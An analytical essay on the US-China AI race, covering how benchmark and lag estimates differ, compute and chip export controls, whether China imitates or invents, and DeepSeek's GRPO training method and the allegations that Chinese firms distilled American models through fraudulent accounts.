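CAISI rates models and test questions on a single scale, a little like chess ratings. A model's chance of solving a problem depends on the difference between its rating and the problem's difficulty, and every 400 points multiply its odds of success by ten. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14. With that formula, the same gap looks very different on easy and hard problems:

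| Problem | DeepSeek V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 solves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | About 3 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Hard | 10% | 61% | 51 points |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek scored within three points of each other on each of three tests of school competition mathematics. But on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

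The Stanford figure is even harder to interpret. *US vs China* calls it 2.7 percentage points, but Arena's ratings aren't percentages. If the best model had a rating of 1,500, a rival 2.7% lower would have about 1,460, and under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the better model about 56% of the time. This shows that many people see little difference between two answers, but not how long the rival needs to catch up.

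On LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15% earlier in 2026, so it has narrowed on that measure. But the DeepSeek model ranked only sixth, and three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

Evaluators measure a lag in months by finding when American models first reached the Chinese model's level. A lag in months is more useful than a gap in points for deciding how long a safety test can take, but the two don't convert neatly. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year on Epoch's index since 2024. At that rate, the eight points between open and closed models would take more than six months to gain, but Epoch measured a lag of four months. One likely reason is that progress comes in jumps. Just after a big American release, a follower can be many points behind the new model and still match the model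 that led a few months earlier.

### How public benchmarks flatter a follower

DeepSeek's own report shows V4 Pro performing about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. So the choice of benchmarks alone can account for nearly the whole range of estimates.

A developer can choose which results to publish and can tune a model for well-known tests, and questions from public tests can end up in the training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, and it included two whose questions aren't public, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek did poorly on both. On ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

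Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Small details of a test can also affect scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with instructions that Z.ai had written for its model, and scores were 5–10% lower without them.

American companies also like to publish flattering results. But old tests favour a follower, because the leader has little room left to improve its scores. Clark thinks open-weight models can look very strong but sometimes can't generalise to new kinds of task.

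It would be wrong to dismiss the Chinese models on these grounds. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but it also came third on an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Graylin doesn't explain how he arrived at two to three months. He mentions that Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the American leaders, so he may have relied on scores that make a gap look small. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, so its figure deserves some caution. But CAISI published its method, and Epoch, which is independent, reached a similar result. Six to eight months is the best estimate for 2026, and Sacks was about right.

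The gap may not be closing, either. In an August 2026 letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) put it at "potentially only 3-6 months". In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricted chips and cracked down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

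If China kept going at the same speed, a seven-month lead would leave plenty of time for a test that takes several weeks, but not for a one-year pause.

### Compute

In 2025 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, measured by the total calculations per second each country's chips could perform. This part of the essay draws mostly on personal conversations, so the figure needs support from other sources.

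Later counts give an even larger advantage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71%, or about 14 times as much. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the American advantage at about 16 to 1. Epoch's March 2025 count gave a ratio of just under 8 to 1, but it covered only 10–20% of the world's computing clusters.

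Because of diminishing returns, sixteen times the compute doesn't give the United States a lead of many years. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of a tenfold advantage at one to two years. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who, based on compute alone, would expect China to be about 13 months behind, roughly twice the lag they see. Distillation may explain much of the difference.

American export controls are a large part of why China has so little compute. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned selling China the fast memory that AI chips need. China's leading chip designer, Huawei, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Even so, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*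 (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

### What chip sales and smuggling do to the lead

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026 under different policies. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. If Washington also allowed large chip sales to China, it would fall to about 2. These ratios cover only new chips, so the total stock would change more slowly.

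The sales didn't go as the Institute for Progress had feared. In January 2026 the Trump administration formally allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, subject to outside review, limits tied to sales in the United States and a 25% fee (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026)). Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Beijing had told its companies to hold off on buying, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

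Chinese companies found other supplies. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that were just under the export limits and are normally used for gaming and design. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of AI chips, some with fake labels. But enforcement can help. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

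Renting chips is the largest channel, and counts of chip ownership miss it. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An operator can also need a licence to start renting those companies chips it already has (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

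Congress is considering further restrictions in the annual defence bill. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed to include three measures, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*):

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
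- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML. Negotiators softened one provision, so these companies could still service restricted machines in China if Washington gave permission.

As of December 4, Congress had not passed the bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures without endorsing them.

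Opponents say that export controls push China to do without American technology. In the Townhall article, a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to restrict satellite exports, after which foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts. Graylin makes a similar argument about chips. The worry is reasonable, and Huawei's growth fits it. But Beijing held its companies back from buying H200s even when Washington allowed it, which suggests that China would build its own chip industry with or without the controls. 80,000 Hours adds that American companies are short of chips, so they would buy most of the chips that China didn't.

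Sacks has said that every month of the lead counts, but as AI czar he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. According to the Institute for Progress's projections, large chip sales would have cut the American advantage in new compute by about four-fifths. Safety rules of the kind now under discussion would reduce that advantage by only a tiny share.

### Applications

China's strongest claim to a lead is in using AI, especially in factories. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. It also adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. More importantly, electricity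 can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Qian's argument is good for training frontier models but weaker for applications, because factories full of robots are part of that industrial use.

The evidence on adoption is more mixed. In April 2026, Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, but 41% more on one.

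But most ChatGPT users never use OpenRouter. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. China appears to lead in industrial robots and to compete strongly in cheap, freely available models, while American companies have more users and far more revenue.

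Delays in using new models could also cancel out a seven-month lead. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for sensitive work, and he mentions reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model.

The military's certification is a check on its own use of a model, and removing an audit of the developer wouldn't speed it up. The certification therefore doesn't show that auditing developers slows the United States, as a defender of the argument from rivalry might claim. Astral Codex Ten makes the same distinction for civilian law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, which could discourage them from adopting it. Rules for frontier developers impose almost no requirements on such users, so they do little to slow the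 United States in the layer where China is strongest.

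## Invention, imitation and scaling in Chinese industry and science

A country can lead in using a technology that others invented. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, although an American car factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961. But copying alone can't put a country ahead in frontier AI, so whether China can overtake the United States depends partly on how often its scientists and engineers do things nobody has done before.

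### Four kinds of work

Invention produces a method or product that did not exist before. Imitation reproduces one that someone else has already shown to work. Incremental improvement makes an existing technology somewhat better, and scaling makes it cheaper, larger or more widely used. Real products are often hard to classify under these definitions.

Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991, and John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas described a cheaper version, lithium iron phosphate, later that decade. Chinese companies invented neither, yet CATL and BYD are now the two largest makers of batteries for electric cars. Most of their work was scaling, but in 2020 BYD introduced long, thin cells that fit straight into a battery pack without the usual modules, which saves space and makes the cheaper chemistry more practical for cars. So although BYD imitated the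 battery itself, Chinese companies developed this way of building a pack.

Solar panels have a similar history. Bell Labs built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the design in most panels sold around 2020 came from the University of New South Wales in Australia. Shi Zhengrong earned his doctorate there before founding Suntech, China's first big solar company, in 2001. Chinese factories now make more than 80% of the world's panels. The Chinese company LONGi has also set several world records for cell efficiency, which requires at least incremental improvement and can't be done by copying alone.

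High-speed rail is closer to pure imitation and scaling. Japan opened the first line in 1964. From 2004 China's railway ministry bought trains from Japanese and European companies and from Canada's Bombardier, and required the sellers to share technology with Chinese manufacturers. China's network is now longer than the rest of the world's combined, but its trains do much the same thing as Japan's.

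The definitions work well for a single method but are hard to apply to a whole industry, because one product contains many methods and a company can imitate some while inventing others. The cases also show that a follower can become the leader without inventing the original product. Buyers of solar panels care mainly about price, so a follower could take the lead by scaling alone. The lead in frontier models is in capability, so scaling would be enough only if the follower could apply known methods on a larger scale than the leader, but China has much less compute.

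### "From 0 to 1" and "from 1 to 10"

Chinese writers often describe creating something from nothing as going "from 0 to 1", and improving it, making it cheaply and selling it widely as going "from 1 to 10". Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, applied the phrases to AI in a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. He thinks China is relatively weak at going from 0 to 1 and strong at going from 1 to 10.

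Huang doesn't want the government to fix the weakness by spending much more on basic research. Foreign governments can block the sale of technologies, he argues, but they can't seal off basic knowledge, so China can use discoveries made elsewhere. He would rather have hospitals, schools and state-owned companies buy AI products, even immature ones, so that developers can improve them as people use them. He also thinks China should aim at "not losing" rather than crushing its opponent.

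Huang is arguing against current policy, so his view does not show that China is content to follow. He complains that anxiety about foreign "chokepoints" has led officials to give basic research a high priority, and that the money often produces papers with little practical use.

Other Chinese scholars disagree about where the country is on the scale. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist, put Chinese technology at around "4 to 7", while some optimists put it at "8 to 10". Huang sides with the less optimistic view after two years of fieldwork among research institutions, large companies and start-ups in southern and eastern China. People there rated Chinese technology lower than the public does, though Huang gives no figures and specialists may judge their own field harshly.

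In batteries, Chinese engineers were still inventing when they were well past 1 on the scale. The scale is misleading in this one respect, because it implies that invention happens only at the start and that everything afterwards is hard work on a known idea.

### What patents count

China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, about six times the American share of 12.1%, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index. But American patents received more than half of all citations by later patents, so China is well behind if inventiveness is judged by citations rather than the number of patents.

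Patent examiners check whether an idea is new, not whether it is important. For years Chinese local governments also paid people to file patents, which gave companies a reason to split one idea into several patents or to patent things they never intended to use. Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi found in 2015 that these subsidies raised the number of patents and encouraged applicants to make narrower claims. In 2021 Beijing told local governments to phase out the payments.

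Citation counts, by contrast, understate the quality of Chinese patents. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and China's patent boom is recent. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also notes that most Chinese AI patents are valid only in China, and treats this as a sign of weaker competitiveness. It probably is one, but it also gives foreign inventors less reason to read these patents, which lowers the citation counts of even the good ones.

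### Where the research money went

Spending on research and development (R&D) is another possible measure. It rose from barely 1% of China's economic output in the 1990s to 2.4% in 2020. *From Imitation to Innovation* (König, Song and colleagues, 2020; published in Econometrica in 2022) is the most careful study of what that spending achieved.

In their model, each company tries to raise its productivity, meaning what it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, by imitating or innovating. An imitator meets another company at random and may learn something if that company is more productive. Suppose it learns from half of its meetings with more productive companies. A company at the 20th percentile of productivity then has a 40% chance of improving, because 80% of the companies it could meet are more productive. A company at the 95th percentile has only a 2.5% chance. If innovation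 succeeds 10% of the time, the weaker company should imitate and the stronger one should innovate. In the full model, innovation costs money, and a company whose attempt fails may still learn from others.

König and colleagues fitted the model to data on Chinese manufacturers from 2007 to 2012, counting every company with R&D spending as an innovator. The companies behaved roughly as the model predicts. The share doing R&D was nearly twice as high among the most productive 1% as among the least productive 10%, and companies that did R&D had faster productivity growth afterwards. The model implied productivity growth of 3.6% a year, close to the actual rate, which the researchers had not used to fit the model.

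They concluded that R&D was already an important source of Chinese growth by 2012. This is good evidence against the idea that Chinese companies only copied. It is weaker evidence of invention in the strict sense, because the study counts a company as an innovator even if it spends its R&D budget on taking apart a German machine. They also found that companies doing R&D were more likely to patent something in later years, which is some further evidence of invention, although Chinese patents have the problems described above.

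Some of the reported R&D spending was fake. A tax programme called InnoCom rewarded companies whose R&D passed certain thresholds, and a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues found that suspiciously many companies reported just enough to qualify. Many had relabelled ordinary expenses as research. In *Innovation versus imitation* (2022), a summary of their work, König and his co-authors estimate that fewer than 10% of companies did this.

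Genuine R&D spending also seems to have produced less in China than elsewhere. König and colleagues cite estimates that a 10% rise in R&D led to about 3% more patents among larger Chinese companies, compared with 6–10% in the United States and Europe. They also applied their model to Taiwan and found that R&D raised productivity more there. If mainland companies had been as good at research as Taiwanese ones, productivity on the mainland would have grown significantly faster.

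### Papers and citations

China also publishes the most AI papers, but estimates of its share of the world total vary. The AI Index puts it at 17.8% in 2024, while *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts it at 35.91% in 2025. China's share can't have doubled in a year, so the two counts must differ in what they include.

Researchers therefore usually count highly cited papers. Min and colleagues used the 20% of computer science papers that other researchers cited most within two years. A country that publishes 80,000 papers should have 16,000 in that group by chance. If it has only 8,000, it scores 0.5. From 2000 to 2019, American AI papers almost always scored above 1.5, while Chinese papers rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, the world average. The United States was still clearly ahead in 2019.

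China has since gained on the United States in the most-cited AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 to China, up from 33 in 2021. The American number fell from 64 to 46 over those years, according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*. If both trends have continued, China has now passed the United States, but a hundred papers is a small sample and the data end in 2024.

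A citation shows that somebody found a paper useful, but not that the paper was original. Researchers often cite surveys and popular datasets, for example. They also tend to cite work from their own country, so papers from a country with many researchers get many domestic citations. Min and colleagues found that at least half the citations of Chinese AI papers came from within China, while more than half the citations of American papers came from abroad.

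Some measures are designed to capture originality directly. One identifies papers that combine sources rarely cited together. Another, the disruption index, is higher when later papers cite a paper without also citing its sources. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A high score suggests that the new paper has replaced its predecessors. But unusual combinations of sources can be worthless, and the disruption index takes years to stabilize and depends on how many sources authors choose to list.

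Publication dates are a less reliable guide to who had an idea first now that AI companies publish less. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how they trained several of their largest. If an American company discovers a method and keeps it secret, and a Chinese company works it out a year later and publishes it, the Chinese company gets the credit. Its researchers would still have invented the method in one sense, since they had no one to copy, but the American company would have had it first.

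### Did China pass the United States at NeurIPS?

AI researchers present much of their best work at a few conferences, and NeurIPS is among the most prestigious. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, examined all the accepted papers and found that China had become the largest contributor. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a separate count, also puts China first.

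An analysis of ICLR, another leading conference, shows how much such results depend on the counting method. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy used several methods to count more than 5,000 papers accepted for the 2026 meeting.

| What is counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025: authors, once for each paper | 12,046 | 9,058 |
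| ICLR 2026: one full credit for every institution on a paper, top 50 institutions only | 44% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026: one credit per paper, split among its institutions | 28.1% | 28.3% |

If two Chinese universities and one American university write a paper together, the second method gives China two credits and the United States one. The third gives China two-thirds of a credit and the United States one-third. Papers with many institutions therefore count for more under the second method. The two countries' shares add to 76% under the second method and 56% under the third, so the third probably includes many institutions outside the top 50. China's largest universities publish a great many papers, and Tsinghua had about twice as many at ICLR as Stanford.

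Counting authors gives more weight to papers with long author lists. Paper Copilot's figure for China also seems to include Hong Kong, which has no entry of its own even though the Chinese University of Hong Kong appears 439 times. Hong Kong's share at ICLR was 7.7%. A similar share at NeurIPS would be about 2,000 authors, and mainland China would still be narrowly ahead without them.

So the claim about NeurIPS is true for authors and institutions, though splitting the credit could turn China's lead into a tie. These counts don't measure the papers' quality. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) note in *From Beijing to San Francisco* that researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers. One was led from China and two from the United States, but three papers are far too few to rank countries by.

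### Imitation as a time lag

Min and colleagues also tried to measure imitation. They took 712,878 AI papers published between 2000 and 2019 and listed the keywords of those written entirely in China and those written entirely in the United States. For each year of American papers, they looked for the year of Chinese papers with the most similar keywords. The American papers of 2007 most resembled the Chinese papers of 2016, so by this measure China was nine years behind.

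The lag averaged 5.6 years from 2000 to 2009. It fell from five years in 2010 to one in 2015 and disappeared in 2018. The authors suggest that China stopped imitating American research topics around then and may now be on an independent path.

One problem with the method is that the data stop in 2019, so the researchers could not have found a long lag for the later years.

| American year | Measured lag | Longest lag the data allow |
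|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9 years | 12 years |
| 2010 | 5 years | 9 years |
| 2015 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 2018 | None | 1 year |

The lag's decline between 2007 and 2015 is real in the sense that longer lags were possible but didn't appear. Its disappearance in 2018 is much weaker evidence, because the American papers of 2018 might most closely resemble Chinese papers of 2021.

The other problem is the measure of similarity, which divides the number of shared keywords by the number of distinct keywords across the two lists. Suppose American papers use 10,000 keywords and Chinese papers use 4,000, all of which are also on the American list. The similarity is 4,000/10,000, or 0.40. Some years later, Chinese papers use 10,000 keywords, of which 6,000 are on the old American list. The similarity is now 6,000/14,000, or about 0.43. It has risen even though the share of Chinese keywords on the American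 list has fallen from 100% to 60%. Some of the lag may therefore show only that China published less. China began to publish more AI papers than the United States in 2014, just before the lag fell to one year.

The general pattern is probably still right, because researchers with different data found it too. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020), a study of 60 years of abstracts for the RAND Corporation, found that China's choice of topics tended to lag America's between 2000 and 2010 and later matched it more closely.

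Working on a topic later is not the same as copying. Chinese universities may only have built their AI departments later. Chinese frontier models are also about seven months behind American ones, and a yearly measure could easily miss a lag that short.

### Why companies imitate

Imitation is often the sensible choice because it is cheaper than invention and less likely to fail. In König and colleagues' model, too much innovation can even slow growth. When very large subsidies push weak companies into research, those companies miss the chance to learn from better ones.

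Chinese policy has given companies additional reasons to avoid risky research. In *Run of the Red Queen* (2011), Dan Breznitz and Michael Murphree argued from interviews that Chinese officials left so much about economic policy uncertain that companies avoided long projects and instead became very good at improving products soon after others had invented them. The companies had to keep improving to stay just behind the frontier, but Breznitz and Murphree thought China could grow rich this way. Their account fits the electronics industry they studied, but interviews can't show how much companies would have invented under clearer rules. The evidence on patent subsidies and tax breaks is stronger, because researchers could see how companies responded to specific incentives.

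Institutions also affect who gets to do research. State-owned and politically connected companies find it easier to get money, whether or not they are the most productive. König and colleagues estimate that reducing such distortions would speed up growth considerably. The estimate comes from a simulation, so its accuracy depends on the model, which fit the data well.

The stage of development matters too. Within China, more productive companies were more likely to do R&D, as one would expect if companies turn to innovation when they run out of things to copy. Taiwan, which is richer, got more from its R&D than China did. But Taiwan also has different institutions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of development from the effect of institutions.

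Huang Ping prefers a cultural explanation. He follows the philosopher Wu Guosheng, who says that Chinese tradition values practical learning and lacks the spirit of "scholarship for its own sake". Wu's theory is one answer to the "Needham Question", in which the historian Joseph Needham asked why modern science arose in the West although China had long been better at applying knowledge of nature. Others give institutional answers, such as the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who blames the imperial civil service examinations for drawing talented people into memorising classics.

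These answers concern events centuries ago, and the cultural one is a poor guide to the present. A tradition thousands of years old can't easily explain why highly cited Chinese papers became so much more common in twenty years. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture, which is one reason König and colleagues chose it for comparison, yet its companies did better research. Practical motives don't rule out invention either, since Bell Labs belonged to a telephone company when it invented the transistor.

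Chinese researchers abroad are further evidence against the cultural explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the United States has kept most of the top Chinese-born AI researchers who already worked there. American laboratories would have little reason to employ them if a Chinese upbringing prevented original work. People who emigrate may differ from those who stay, but Chinese researchers no longer need to emigrate to do well. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* notes that a team educated entirely in China built DeepSeek's model, and puts "cultural and structural conditions" at the core of the competition with the United States. Writers have therefore used culture to explain both why China lags and why it is winning, and it explains very little unless someone says in advance what Chinese culture should make impossible.

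### A trait or a phase

The United States began as an imitator. Britain had banned the export of its spinning machines, but Samuel Slater memorised their design and helped build a mill in Rhode Island in 1790. Japanese companies licensed the transistor from America in the 1950s, and by 1991 one of them was selling the first lithium-ion batteries. Samsung licensed memory chip designs from the American company Micron in 1983. South Korea now makes most of the advanced memory used in AI chips and has more AI patents per person than any other country.

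Min and colleagues compare China with these earlier cases and find that it has relied less on foreign companies than South Korea did. More than 70% of the AI papers with a Chinese author had only Chinese authors, and fewer than 12% were collaborations with Americans. The state has also played a larger role. They think China imitated, and then began to differentiate, faster than its neighbours had.

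Japan, South Korea and the United States are favourable comparisons, though, because all three moved from imitation to invention. The Soviet Union began copying IBM's computers in the late 1960s and fell further behind. Zheng Yongnian calls this danger the "middle-technology trap", in which a country becomes good at using other people's inventions but doesn't progress to making its own. China still depends on foreign companies for the best chipmaking tools, industrial software and precision instruments, so it could be stuck in some industries while it leads in others.

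On the whole, the evidence fits the view that imitation is a phase in China's development much better than the view that it is a permanent trait. Chinese research has moved towards the frontier on nearly every measure, including those on which it still trails. American officials who expect China to remain an imitator because it has been one would have to explain why it would stop changing now.

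## What Chinese AI laboratories copied and what they originated

All of China's leading AI models descend from American work. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model (which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 that one such model could do many tasks nobody had trained it for, and with ChatGPT in 2022 that the public wanted to use one. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek imitated this basic technology. Alibaba announced its first Qwen model in April 2023. Yang Zhilin started Moonshot AI that spring, and Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund, started DeepSeek a few months later.

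But the transformer contains one important invention made in China, although for an American employer. In 2015, before any of these companies existed, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections. Each layer of a network adds its result to its input instead of replacing that input, which lets developers train networks with a hundred layers or more. Swiss researchers had published a related, more complicated idea a few months earlier. American language models depend on residual connections as much as Chinese ones do.

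### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI published o1's test scores but hid most of its reasoning and did not explain the training in detail. DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November and released the finished version, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1's preview. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it trained the model.

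As a product, R1 was an imitation, because OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible. DeepSeek still had to work out how to build one. It had published an important part of the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in the paper *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1.

GRPO deals with a problem of credit. A correct answer to an easy question tells the developer little, while a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong is worth reinforcing. The developer therefore needs to know how well the model normally does on each question. With the usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, developers train a second model to predict this, and the second model can be as large as the first. With GRPO, they have the model answer the same question several times and compare the answers with one another:

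score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose only one of the model's four answers is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the right one. If all four are right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Researchers in Amsterdam had already compared an answer with the average of several others in 2019, so GRPO improved on an existing idea, but it saves a great deal of memory.

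DeepSeek then used GRPO on its general-purpose model V3, rewarding it mainly for answers that a computer could check. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from about 16% to over 70% without any worked examples of reasoning from DeepSeek. OpenAI may well have done something similar privately, but nobody had published such a result at this scale.

Even if DeepSeek copied none of o1's output, it learned from o1 that this kind of training works on large models. It could therefore use its limited compute on the idea with much less fear of wasting it.

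### How distillation works

A follower can also train its own model on a leading model's outputs. Researchers at Google popularised this technique, called distillation, in 2015. In its original form, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible outputs. If the larger model gives the next word a 60% chance of being "doctor", 30% "nurse" and 10% "lawyer", the smaller one learns more from those probabilities than from seeing only the word "doctor".

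Companies usually don't let customers see all these probabilities, so a competitor works with text. It writes a large number of questions, sends them to the stronger model, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the good ones. If the questions are varied enough, its model also gets better at questions that weren't on the list. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use the stronger model. A competitor can ask it for step-by-step reasoning, have it clean up training data, or have it grade another model's work during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially useful when a simple program can't check the result, such as a long program translated into another programming language.

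DeepSeek's R1 paper reports an experiment on how much distillation can achieve. The researchers took a medium-sized Qwen model from Alibaba and trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. On the same kind of mathematics exam, the first copy scored 47% and the second about 73%. Copying a stronger model was the better way to improve a weaker one, but the researchers concluded that surpassing the best existing models would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

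### The allegations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless answers to politically sensitive questions |
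| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and that some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

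This evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor that also supports export controls, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also says that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges alone isn't enough to show that.

CNAS argues that the amounts of data were large enough to matter, but its figures are much stronger evidence about MiniMax than about DeepSeek, at least for the exchanges that Anthropic detected. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1. CNAS concludes that each company's share would be far larger than that, even if it were only a third of the total. But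 DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it got about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's examples. On the same assumption, MiniMax would have got more than 100 billion.

In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused six companies of distillation: the three that Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

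DeepSeek had already denied that R1's success depended on its rivals' output, in documents accompanying the version of its paper published in *Nature* in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The US agencies say DeepSeek did use distilled data to train R1. Neither side has published the training data, so outsiders can't settle the question. But other researchers soon used reinforcement learning to get similar improvements in small models, which makes DeepSeek's account of its method believable.

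China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Many Americans agree with part of this. In July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, urging politicians not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised copying (Caixin Global, 2026). Elon Musk has said his own company used OpenAI's models to develop Grok. The ministry is right that distillation is standard engineering, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate, but that defence doesn't cover using fake accounts or using a service whose owner has forbidden it.

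### DeepSeek's ways of saving memory and compute

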